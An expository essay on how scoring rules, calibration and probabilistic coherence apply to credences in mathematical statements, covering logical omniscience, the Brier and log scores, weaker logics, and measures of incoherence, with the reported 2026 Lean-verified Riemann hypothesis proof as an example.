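# Scoring rules and calibration for probabilities assigned to mathematical statements

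## What it means to score a probability for a mathematical statement

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the truth is known. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain the next day, for example, the formula returns a score that depends on whether it rains. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. People also attach probabilities to mathematical statements. A number theorist may think a conjecture 90% likely, and an AI system may report how sure it is of an answer. Unlike the next day's weather, a mathematical statement is already true or false, but the person or system giving the probability has not done the reasoning that would show which.

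In 1967 the statistician Leonard J. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, raised a difficulty with applying that theory to mathematical statements. Suppose a person must bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the standard theory in full, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet could pay. Most people would instead reason that there are ten possible digits, that they know of nothing favouring any one of them, and that odds of nine to one against a particular digit are therefore fair. The standard theory does not permit this, though it seems a sensible way to bet.

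### Deductive uncertainty and logical omniscience

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. We don't know whether it will rain tomorrow because nobody has observed it yet. The 10^100th decimal digit of π follows from what mathematicians already know, and we are uncertain about it only because we lack the reasoning power to derive it. MacFie calls this second kind deductive uncertainty. It still allows for partial knowledge, so a person who learned that the digit was odd would naturally spread their belief evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

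The conflict with ordinary probability theory takes only a few lines to derive. Applied to statements, the theory has three basic rules. No probability is negative. A statement that holds by logic alone has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Now suppose that A logically implies B. Then B can hold in two incompatible ways, either together with A or without it, so

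P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A). Let A be the axioms of arithmetic, which a person accepts with certainty, and let B be any theorem that follows from them. P(A) is 1, so P(B) is also 1, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. For the digit of π, exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on follows from the axioms. That statement must have probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, so none of them can have probability one-tenth.

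Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, meaning certainty of every logical consequence of what one knows. It has the odd result that no one can learn anything by computation. Under the theory, a person who works out the digit and finds a 7 has learned nothing, because 7 already had probability 1. The theory also ignores the time and effort that calculation takes, so it cannot justify Savage's bettor in deciding that the calculation is not worth doing.

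Mathematicians have nevertheless talked in this way for a long time. MacFie quotes an example from the logician Kurt Gödel about the statement that for each n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. Gödel held that the probability of this statement converges toward 1 as one verifies it for greater and greater n. George Boolos, introducing Gödel's text, wondered for which n the probability would pass 0.999, and whether the question made sense at all. MacFie addresses the second doubt by defining the probability through betting. A person's credence in a statement, meaning their degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is the price at which they would accept either side of a bet on it. This definition works as well for π as for the weather, but it does not determine which credence would be a good one.

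### Three things the number may describe

Much confusion about probabilities in mathematics comes from not saying what they are probabilities of. Someone who says "90%" about a famous conjecture may mean that the conjecture is true, that somebody will prove it by a certain date, that a certain prover will prove it within a given budget of time or computing, or that the proof in a particular manuscript is correct.

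The Riemann hypothesis shows that predicting when a statement will be proved is different from judging how likely it is to be true. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof found with the company's AI system Claude and written in the formal language Lean, so that a program can check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as remarking that one week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. That forecast was compatible with either near certainty or serious doubt that the hypothesis was true.

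Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, so someone who knew only that a new one had arrived had good reason to give it a very low probability. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then rebuilt the Lean code and rechecked it. By the next day he put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*. Over those two days, a mathematician who had always believed the hypothesis would have barely changed their credence in it, but their credence in the proof would have risen from near 0 to near 1. The earlier failed attempts were wrong proofs of a true statement, so a referee who gave each a 1% chance of being correct was right to do so.

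A correct proof establishes its statement, so the probability that a statement is true must be at least as high as the probability that a given proof of it is correct, or that a correct proof appears by some date. It can be higher than either. Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture is 95% likely to be true and 10% likely to be proved within five years, and five years pass without a proof. The 10% was a good forecast, but this outcome can't be used to score the 95%, which was the probability that the conjecture is true.

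They also differ in how far they involve deductive uncertainty. Whether a proof appears by 2030 depends on who works on the problem and what machines they have, and standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about such facts. Whether a given text is a valid proof is a mathematical fact, though a patient reader can usually check it. Whether a prover succeeds within a budget may or may not involve deductive uncertainty, depending on the prover. If the prover is a team of people, its success is an ordinary event. If it is a fixed program with no randomness, whether it finds a proof within an hour is already determined, and a person who has not run it is in the same position as Savage's bettor. The truth of the statement is the hardest of the three to grade, because no deadline guarantees an answer.

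### The Brier score and the log score

Two scoring rules account for most of what follows. Let x be the stated probability and let v be the truth value, 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference (x − v)². The log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true. That makes it −ln x for a true statement and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. In both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so theirs have the opposite sign, and their version of the Brier score counts the error on "true" and the error on "false" separately, which doubles it.)

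| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Log, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score and the log score both penalize a probability more the further it is from the truth, but they differ at the extremes. A person who states 100% for something false loses one point under the Brier score, hardly more than for stating 99%. Under the log score the loss is infinite, so no later success can make up for it.

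What recommends both is that they are strictly proper, which means that only stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one differentiation. Let q be the person's real credence and x the number they state. With probability q the statement is true and the score is (1 − x)². With probability 1 − q it is false and the score is x². The expected score is

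E(x) = q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x².

Its derivative is

E′(x) = −2q(1 − x) + 2(1 − q)x = 2(x − q),

which is zero only at x = q. The second derivative is 2, a positive number, so this point is the one minimum. Multiplying out gives the same result in another form, E(x) = (x − q)² + q(1 − q). The person cannot avoid the second term, and any departure from honesty adds the square of its size. With a real credence of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. The log score works similarly. Its expected value has the derivative (x − q)/(x(1 − x)), which is again zero only at x = q.

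Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. One is the plain distance between x and v, without the square. A person with a credence of 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 from stating 70% but only 0.30 from stating 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery give a close relative of this rule, the linear score, as an example of an intuitively appealing but improper score. They also show that strictly proper rules are plentiful, since every bounded, strictly convex function (one whose graph curves upward throughout) generates one. Strict propriety is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't determine which score to use.

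### Where the demonstration depends on chance

The calculation above weights the two outcomes by q and 1 − q, as though a biased coin flip determined the truth value. MacFie makes this assumption explicit when defining strict propriety, where stating y is optimal if one assumes that the truth value is a random variable that equals 1 with probability y. The assumption is harmless enough for rain, but it is the point in dispute for a digit of π, because the digit can have only one value.

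Part of the argument survives if we read the expectation as the person's own calculation, weighted by their degrees of belief. The person then only has to treat "true" and "false" as two possibilities whose weights sum to 1, which requires neither that mathematics be random nor that the person be logically omniscient. MacFie adds that betting on one statement and being scored on one statement are both simple decisions, in which the only hard computation is the statement itself, and concludes that the two remain equivalent for a reasoner with limited computing power. A strictly proper score therefore still gives such a reasoner a motive to report an honest probability for a conjecture.

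A low score is much less clearly a sign of good thinking for a conjecture than for a rain forecast. If the conjecture is true, the actual score for a probability x is (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1. As MacFie observes, for a problem with a single input the best output is obviously the truth value. A person who declares on a whim that the 10^100th digit is certainly 7, and happens to be right, gets a perfect score and beats everyone who said one-tenth. A forecaster who says rain is certain can also get a perfect score by luck, but there one can answer that the atmosphere left the matter open and the chance was 70%. The digit has no such chance, so anyone who calls the guesser lucky must mean something else by it and explain what that is.

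Savage's difficulty also applies here. The demonstration compares different numbers that a person might state after the same amount of thinking, and leaves out the option of thinking for longer. Anyone who computes the digit will score 0, and the scoring rule does not account for the computer time used. MacFie concludes that a theory of deductive uncertainty needs a measure of how good the probabilities are and a way to weigh that quality against the computation needed to produce them. The simplest way is to set a limit on computation and compare only the methods that stay within it.

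### Calibration and discrimination

Scores become more informative when a reasoner has judged many statements, because one can then examine how the reasoner went wrong. A reasoner is calibrated if, among the statements given probability p, a fraction p are true. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate true statements from false ones. Much of the literature calls these properties reliability and resolution, while *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls them calibration and discrimination.

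Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits exactly into parts that measure them. Group the N statements by the probability the reasoner gave. Let n be the number of statements in a group, p the probability stated for that group, f the fraction of the group that is true, and b the base rate, which is the fraction true in the whole set. Then

Brier score = (average of (f − p)²) − (average of (f − b)²) + b(1 − b),

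where each group counts in proportion to its share n/N. The first term is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, and it carries a minus sign because more of it lowers the score. The third is the base-rate variance, which depends only on the set of statements and not on the reasoner at all.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains these terms by comparing scores. The calibration error is the amount by which the score would improve if every stated probability were replaced by the fraction of statements in its group that were true. The base-rate variance is the score of a reasoner who always states the base rate, and discrimination is the amount by which the corrected probabilities improve on that score.

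Suppose two reasoners assign probabilities to the same 100 mathematical statements, half of which are true. Reasoner A assigns 50% to every statement. The squared error is 0.25 whether a statement is true or false, so A scores 0.25. Reasoner B assigns 90% to fifty statements, of which 40 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 10 are true. In the first group, the 40 true statements have a squared error of 0.01 each and the 10 false ones 0.81 each, for a total of 8.5. The second group has the same total, since its 40 false statements have an error of 0.01 each and its 10 true ones 0.81 each. The total over all 100 statements is 17, so B scores 0.17.

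| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reasoner B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

B is miscalibrated, since only 80% of the statements it calls 90% likely are true, but it still has the better score. Its overconfidence adds 0.01 to the score, while its ability to tell the two kinds of statement apart lowers the score by 0.09. If B said 80% and 20% instead, its score would fall to 0.16.

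A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any mathematics. If we take any list of statements and add the negation of each, exactly half of the resulting list is true. A forecaster who assigns 50% to every statement on it is therefore calibrated. For this reason, a report that a person or machine is well calibrated about mathematics means little until we also know how well they discriminate between true and false statements.

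B's advantage over A depends somewhat on the choice of score. Under the log score, A gets 0.69 and B gets 0.54, so B still does better. But if B had said 99% and 1% for the same two groups, B's Brier score would be 0.20, still better than A's, while B's log score would be 0.93, worse than A's. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general, so calibration error and discrimination are meaningful under either rule. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to how much they reward discrimination.

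The decomposition is harder to use when few statements have been settled (proved or refuted), as may be the case in mathematics. It needs several statements at each stated probability. If a reasoner gives 100 different probabilities to 100 statements, every group has one member, and its fraction true is 0 or 1. The formula then gives the maximum possible discrimination and counts the entire Brier score as calibration error, but neither result is meaningful. Analysts usually round the probabilities into wider groups, but Siegert notes that the terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* also warns that the estimated components are biased and that their sizes are often hard to interpret.

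Comparing scores across different sets of statements can also mislead. If 95 of 100 statements are true, a reasoner who assigns 95% to every one scores 0.0475, which is far better than B's 0.17 but shows no more insight than A had. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

An older objection is that mathematical statements shouldn't be grouped at all. MacFie cites Gottlob Frege, who thought mathematics was poorly suited to induction because it lacks the uniformity found in other fields. A person may give 90% to both a claim about a digit of π and a conjecture about prime numbers, but the two have little in common, and it is not obvious that the truth of one bears on how well the person judged the other. MacFie grants that such statements are not independent draws from one population. The defence is that people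 tend to apply the same rules of thumb to many problems, so a record over many statements can be evidence about those rules even if it reveals little about any single judgement.

### Four standards for a good probability

If the truth value alone cannot show whether a credence of one-tenth in a digit of π was a good one, another standard is needed, and there are four main proposals. The first requires coherence, or obedience to the laws of probability, but only relative to a weaker logic, so that a reasoner may stay uncertain about consequences it lacks the means to deduce. The second grades the method that produces the probabilities, rather than each probability, by its average score over many problems of the same kind. The third returns to Savage's bettor and counts probabilities as good enough when no bettor with limited computing power could make unlimited profits from them at limited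 risk. The fourth treats a probability as a summary of the heuristic evidence for a statement and judges it by how faithfully it reflects that evidence, even when the evidence favored the wrong answer.

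## How coherence applies to a reasoner who does not know all of logic

### Why incoherent credences do worse whatever the truth

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who assigns 60% probability to both the conjecture and its negation has made a mistake, and recognizing it requires no number theory. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, explained such mistakes with a betting game. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) describes the game. A Bookie states a credence in each of several statements, which becomes the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A Gambler then chooses how much to trade at each price and whether the Bookie must buy or sell. The Bookie's credences are incoherent if the Gambler can choose trades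 that make money however the facts turn out.

In the Goldbach case, the Gambler makes the Bookie buy one bet on the conjecture and one on its negation. The Bookie pays 1.20 for the pair, collects 1 on whichever statement is true, and loses 0.20 either way. De Finetti proved that a Bookie is safe from sure losses of this kind exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave a parallel argument based on accuracy instead of money. Suppose a reasoner assigns credence 0.6 to Goldbach's conjecture and 0.6 to its negation. If the conjecture is true, the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36, which total 0.52. If it is false, the two scores swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 in either case. The incoherent pair is therefore worse than a coherent pair whether or not the conjecture is true, and philosophers call it accuracy-dominated.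 It is also worse under the log score, with a total of 1.43 compared with 1.39.

The reason can be seen on a graph with the credence in the conjecture on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if the conjecture is true and at (0, 1) if it is false, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the person's point to the true one. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these two corners. The nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the segment joining them is perpendicular to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is therefore 0.52, the sum of the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner, 0.50, and the squared length of the segment, 0.02.

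Given any set of possible worlds, each world has a list of the truth values that the statements take there, and the coherent credences are the weighted averages of those lists. Under any continuous, strictly proper score that is added up over the statements, a set of credences is accuracy-dominated if and only if it is incoherent. Joel Predd and colleagues proved this general result in 2009, and Pettigrew (2020) states it in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. By de Finetti's theorem, the coherent credences are also exactly those that avoid sure losses.

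### Why the same argument demands certainty in mathematics

These theorems hold for any set of worlds, so what they require of a reasoner depends on which worlds we count as possible. It rains in some possible worlds and not in others, but a mathematical statement seems to have the same truth value in all of them. Seidenfeld and colleagues give the example of the sixth decimal digit of π. It is 2 in every state of the world, so a Bookie who prices it at anything other than 2 faces a sure loss.

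If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is true in every possible world, and the line between the two corners shrinks to the single point (1, 0), which is credence 1 in the conjecture and 0 in its negation. The credences 0.5 and 0.5, which beat 0.6 and 0.6 earlier, now have a total penalty of 0.50 in every possible world, while 1 and 0 have none. Even 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of 0.0002. If the conjecture is false, the only acceptable point is (0, 1). The argument that ruled out 0.6 and 0.6 therefore rules out every credence strictly between 0 and 1.

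Logicians often take the possible worlds to be the models of the axioms, meaning all the structures in which the axioms hold. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is then in effect uncertain about which model is the true system of natural numbers. The reasoner can therefore have an intermediate credence in a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. But every provable statement holds in all the models, so, as Yuan notes, the reasoner still cannot be uncertain about the digits of π.

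The two uses of the argument differ in what the person can do about the criticism. Someone who assigns 0.6 to a conjecture about even numbers and 0.6 to its negation can work out that 0.5 and 0.5 would be better without learning anything about even numbers. If they already assign 0.5 to each, they can work out only that either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1 would be better, and they would have to settle the conjecture to know which.

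### Weaker logics

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's difficulty in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, printed directly after Savage's paper in *Philosophy of Science* in 1967. He changed which worlds count, including every world that the person has not yet ruled out. A beginner who has never seen Euclid's proof may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. Coherence then requires only that the person's credences be a weighted average over the worlds they have not ruled out.

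Later authors fixed the set of worlds by a rule. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) addresses a puzzle from the philosophy of science. Einstein's theory of gravitation gained support because it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury, but astronomers were already certain of the oddity, so observing it could not have raised anyone's credence in the theory. Einstein discovered that the theory entailed the oddity. Standard probability theory can't represent this as a discovery, since an entailment has probability 1 from the start.

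Garber treats a sentence such as "the theory entails the result" as a single unit, ignoring its inner logical structure. A possible world is any assignment of true or false to such units, with "and", "or" and "not" working as usual. Garber excludes only the worlds in which a theory is true and entails a result but the result is false, because they conflict with the meaning of "entails". Coherence requires probabilities over the remaining worlds to obey the ordinary laws of probability, so a person can coherently be unsure whether an entailment holds and change their mind about the theory on finding out.

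David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave a mathematical example of this kind of learning in a comment on Yuan's article. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula you have worked out for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. A friend tells you that your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is set to zero. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula would reproduce it. If you had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing this check, your probability that it would pass was 50% + 10% = 60%, and your credence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

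It is disputed whether opaque sentences solve Garber's original puzzle; Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that they do not and that the approach has serious internal difficulties. For mathematics, the more pressing problem is that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of everything that follows by "and", "or" and "not" alone. Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned to check formulas with truth tables and is given Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The formula is true in every row of its table, but a student who hasn't yet filled in the rows is surely not irrational to be unsure of it. Garber's worlds do not allow this uncertainty.

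In the 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, the logician Haim Gaifman describes a reasoner who works inside a local algebra, a finite set of sentences together with the logical relations that limited reasoning has established among them. The possible worlds are the ways of marking those sentences true or false that respect those relations. The reasoner's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability inside the algebra. Two equivalent sentences may therefore have different credences until further reasoning connects them and the reasoner moves to a larger algebra.

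Pettigrew returns to Hacking's version, in which no rule fixes the worlds in advance, and works out its consequences. The table uses three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B", and shows how the requirements of coherence grow as a person notices more.

| What the person has noticed | Possible worlds | What coherence demands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Nothing |
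| C means "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as likely as A and as B, and no likelier than their sum |
| A and B also cannot both be true | 3 | The credence in C is the sum of the credences in A and B |

On this view, the person who gave 60% both to Goldbach's conjecture and to its negation may have been coherent. If the two statements were written in different notation and the person had not noticed that one negated the other, all four combinations of truth values were possible worlds for them, and any pair of credences was coherent. Once they notice, they can rule out the two worlds in which the statements are both true or both false, and the credences must add up to 100%.

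The fewer logical relations a reasoner has noticed, the less coherence requires of them, and a reasoner who has noticed none cannot be incoherent. Coherence also does not distinguish good credences from bad ones among those it permits. Giving 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of π is coherent, but so is giving 91% to the value 7 and 1% to each of the others. Checking for coherence can reveal faults in how several credences fit together. This does not require knowing which statements are true, so it also works for statements that nobody has settled.

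### How a reasoner should learn logic, and how much

Pettigrew allows for learning through thought alone by treating a deduction, like an observation, as something that rules out worlds. Suppose a person knows that C means "A or B" and gives 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. These credences fit the following weights on the four remaining worlds: 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. The person then works out that A and B cannot both be true. This rules out the first world, and dividing the other weights by their total of 10/12 makes them 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C.

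Pettigrew calls this superconditioning. He shows that any other plan for updating can lead to a sure loss across the two times, and that some other pairing of earlier credences and plan is more accurate than the person's own in every world. The theorem does not cover how good the starting weights are, and the person must get those weights from somewhere else.

Some philosophers doubt that a standard this tolerant requires anything. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects that any proposition might be one that somebody hasn't ruled out, so the demand for certainty would never apply. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There is no proposition that everybody must be certain of, but each person has ruled out some worlds and must be certain of whatever is true in all the others. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times is irrational to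 give it a probability of 50%, though a beginner would not be.

Dogramaci also observes that if rationality requires a person to take every simple logical step, then a perfectly rational person must be logically omniscient, because a long proof is a chain of simple steps. Anyone who rejects this conclusion needs a reason why the requirement stops somewhere along the chain.

Pettigrew uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 to argue that whether you ought to settle a statement, by working out if it is true, depends on the cost of doing so. Suppose you are 60% sure of a statement and somebody offers you a bet that wins $10 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. If you decide now, you accept, and you expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2. If you first settle the statement, you will accept only if it is true, and you expect to gain 0.6 × 10 = $6. Settling it adds $4 to your expected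 gain, so you ought to do the work if it would cost less than $4, but not if it would cost more. By Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected gain. Pettigrew adds a version for accuracy, in which settling the statement is expected to improve the Brier score, here from 0.24 to 0.

This account largely answers Savage, who had asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking and suspected that it could not without paradox. It explains why the bettor may leave the remote digit uncomputed, and why we blame people more for missing an easy inference than a hard one. It also explains why omniscience looks like an ideal, since a being that could reason without effort would have no excuse for leaving any reasoning undone. As Pettigrew acknowledges, the account tells a person what to do after ruling out a world but not how actual reasoning gets them to that point. Others,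 including Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) in *Logical Induction*, require full coherence only in the limit as time goes on.

### What does a bet pay in an impossible world?

Seidenfeld and colleagues reject the whole family of weaker logics. They object that a person's actual uncertainty need not match any of the proposed restrictions. Somebody may be sure of a deep theorem they read in a textbook but unsure of a short tautology, and no simple rule about which inferences count will reproduce that pattern. They also object that none of the proposals includes a decision theory that shows how to act on the modified probabilities. Hacking lets each person determine the worlds, and they ask what difference then remains between coherent and incoherent.

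The trouble over decisions is easiest to see with a bet. A bet that the sixth decimal digit of π is 7 loses, because the digit is 2. A weaker logic may include a world in which the digit is 7 and the bet wins, but nobody can collect money in that world. A Gambler who has computed the digit can sell this bet to the Bookie at any price above zero and be certain of a profit, so it is unclear in what sense the Bookie's credences are safe.

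Defenders of the weaker logics can answer that coherence never protected anyone from a better-informed opponent. A Gambler who has already seen how a coin landed can take money even from a coherent Bookie. Coherence rules out only losses that the Bookie could have foreseen from what the Bookie knew. Pettigrew defends Hacking's choice of worlds on this ground, arguing that being rational means doing one's best as judged from one's own limited perspective. Bets still pay according to the real digits, and the impossible worlds are used only to describe what the Bookie can foresee. Pettigrew's use of Good's theorem, published the year after these objections, also supplies at least part of the missing theory of decision, and the table above shows what remains of the difference between coherent and incoherent credences.

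Garber and Gaifman have more trouble answering the objection that thought follows no such algebra. They can call their restrictions idealizations, like the frictionless plane in physics, but then they must explain why one idealization is better than another. Pettigrew in effect concedes the point when he lists it as an advantage of Hacking's approach that it need not confine a person's reasoning to an impoverished language. Because of that freedom, however, an outsider cannot say which credences are coherent for a person without first finding out what the person has ruled out.

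### Good's Stooge

Another way to preserve coherence is to hide the mathematics from the reasoner. I. J. Good imagined a Statistician whose assistant, the Stooge, sees all the data and passes on only as much as the Statistician asks for. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to the digits of π.

Their Statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 but not what comes next. The probability that a point picked at random inside a circle falls inside the largest square that fits in the circle is the square's area divided by the circle's, or 2/π. The Statistician knows this formula and can work out that the probability begins 0.6366, but the next digit could be 1 or 2. Somebody offers a bet on the square at a price of 0.63662. The Statistician can't tell whether the price is too high, despite having a formula for the exact probability.

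The Stooge turns this into an ordinary problem in statistics by drawing random points from a circle of radius √2 centred on zero, so that the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1). The Stooge can tell whether a point lies in the square without knowing π, by checking that both coordinates are between −1 and 1. The Statistician hears "in" or "out" for each point, and learns nothing else about the region except that it can be constructed with ruler and compass. For the Statistician, the chance of "in" is an unknown number, and it is coherent to spread belief evenly over all its possible values.

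In the example, the Stooge draws 10^16 points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall inside. The Statistician then assigns more than 99.9% probability to values between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the unknown number is 2/π, and so can assign a credence of at least 99.9% to the sixth digit of π after the decimal point being 2.

Seidenfeld and colleagues do not think this solves the problem. The Statistician has stayed coherent only by not being told that the region is a square inscribed in the circle, and the Stooge needs that fact to classify the points. It is also unclear how to write the Stooge's instructions in general. To have the right facts hidden, the Statistician would have to say precisely what they know about π and what they have overlooked, and people can seldom describe what they have overlooked.

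### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer a proposal they had already made in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2012, which is to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and then ask how incoherent it is. De Finetti's test only classifies prices as coherent or incoherent. Rounding a Bookie's coherent prices to ten decimal places may make them incoherent, and so may rounding them to two, but it would be odd to call the two results equally defective.

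The size of the sure loss cannot measure incoherence by itself, because the Gambler can double it by doubling every stake. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the guaranteed loss by an escrow, a sum that reflects the size of the bets, and let the Gambler choose the stakes that maximize this ratio. They consider three kinds of escrow. The person who gives 0.6 to Goldbach's conjecture and 0.6 to its negation has a guaranteed loss of 0.20, and if the escrows of the two bets are added together, each kind of escrow gives a different rate of incoherence.

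| Measure | Escrow | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | The most the Bookie could lose on each bet, 0.60 + 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Rate of gain | The most the Gambler could lose on each bet, 0.40 + 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Neutral rate | The stakes themselves, 1 + 1 | 0.10 |

The choice of escrow can also change which bets best expose the fault. Suppose the Bookie will pay 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for bets on three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. With equal stakes on all three, the sure loss is 0.5, and the rates of loss and gain are both 1/3. The Gambler can get the highest rate of gain by leaving out the third bet. This lowers the sure loss to 0.3, but it also lowers the most the Gambler could lose to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the rate of gain rises to 3/7.

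For a single mathematical statement, two of the three measures, the rate of loss and the rate of gain, are not usable. Suppose the statement is true and the Bookie prices it at 0.9. The Gambler buys, and the Bookie loses 0.1 in every possible world. The most the Bookie could lose on the bet is also 0.1, so the rate of loss is 1, as it would be at a price of 0.5 or 0.999. The Gambler cannot lose anything, so calculating the rate of gain would require dividing by zero. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the neutral rate for failures of logical omniscience. It changes smoothly with the price, and for a single constant it equals the distance between the stated price and the true value.

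That distance has a serious defect as a score because it is the unsquared error, which is not strictly proper and rewards exaggeration. If Savage's bettor has a credence of one-tenth that a digit of π is 7, the expected neutral rate is 0.18 from stating one-tenth and only 0.10 from stating 0. Someone who reasoned this way about each of the ten possible digits would state 0 for all of them. Those statements are obviously incoherent, because one of the ten digits must be right, whereas the incoherence in stating one-tenth for each was hidden.

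Seidenfeld and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed the measure to describe how exposed a set of credences is, not to reward people for reporting their credences honestly. But that means it can't serve as the scoring rule in a contest. A reasoner also can't use it on a single unproved statement, because calculating the distance to the true value requires knowing that value. The measure can be calculated in advance only where the logical relations between statements are known, as they are for a conjecture and its negation.

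### How to reason from an incoherent position

An incoherent reasoner still has to set new prices, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to do so without increasing the rate of loss. Suppose the Bookie's prices for a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to q, which may not be 1, and someone asks for the price of a new bet that pays a different amount in each outcome. The natural starting point is the pseudo-expectation, which is the sum of each payment multiplied by the Bookie's price for that outcome, as though the prices were real probabilities. If q is 1, the pseudo-expectation is the correct price. Otherwise, a range of prices leaves the rate of loss unchanged.

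Suppose a bet pays $10 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $20 if it is false. If the price for each outcome is 0.6, q is 1.2 and the pseudo-expectation is 6 + 12 = $18. When q is greater than 1, the safe range runs from the pseudo-expectation minus (q − 1) times the largest payment to the pseudo-expectation minus (q − 1) times the smallest, provided that both ends lie between the smallest and largest payments. Here the range is $14 to $16. At $16 the Gambler can still secure a rate of loss of 1/6, as before. At $18, the Gambler can sell the new bet together with ten bets on the conjecture, which guarantees the buyer a loss of $4 against an escrow of $14, a rate of 2/7. The pseudo-expectation is too high here because the guaranteed $10 is worth $12 at the inflated prices.

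Seidenfeld and colleagues show that an incoherent person can set odds on one important kind of bet as a coherent person would, without correction, and not increase the rate of loss. Suppose the Bookie has prices for three exclusive outcomes and must set odds on the third against the first, with the bet called off if the second occurs. The Bookie can divide the price of the third by the sum of the prices of the first and third, which is the usual formula for a conditional probability.

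They also conclude that a person can learn from data despite starting with incoherent beliefs. Suppose the person's initial beliefs about an unknown quantity are incoherent, but their beliefs about how the data depend on it are coherent and they update by Bayes's rule. If the initial beliefs rule out no possible value, and different values lead to different patterns of data, then as data accumulate the beliefs almost surely converge to the true value and the neutral rate of incoherence falls to zero. The Statistician therefore doesn't need the Stooge. Even knowing that the unknown chance is 2/π, the Statistician can spread belief over all its possible values, admit that this is incoherent, sample points from the circle, and learn the digits of π.

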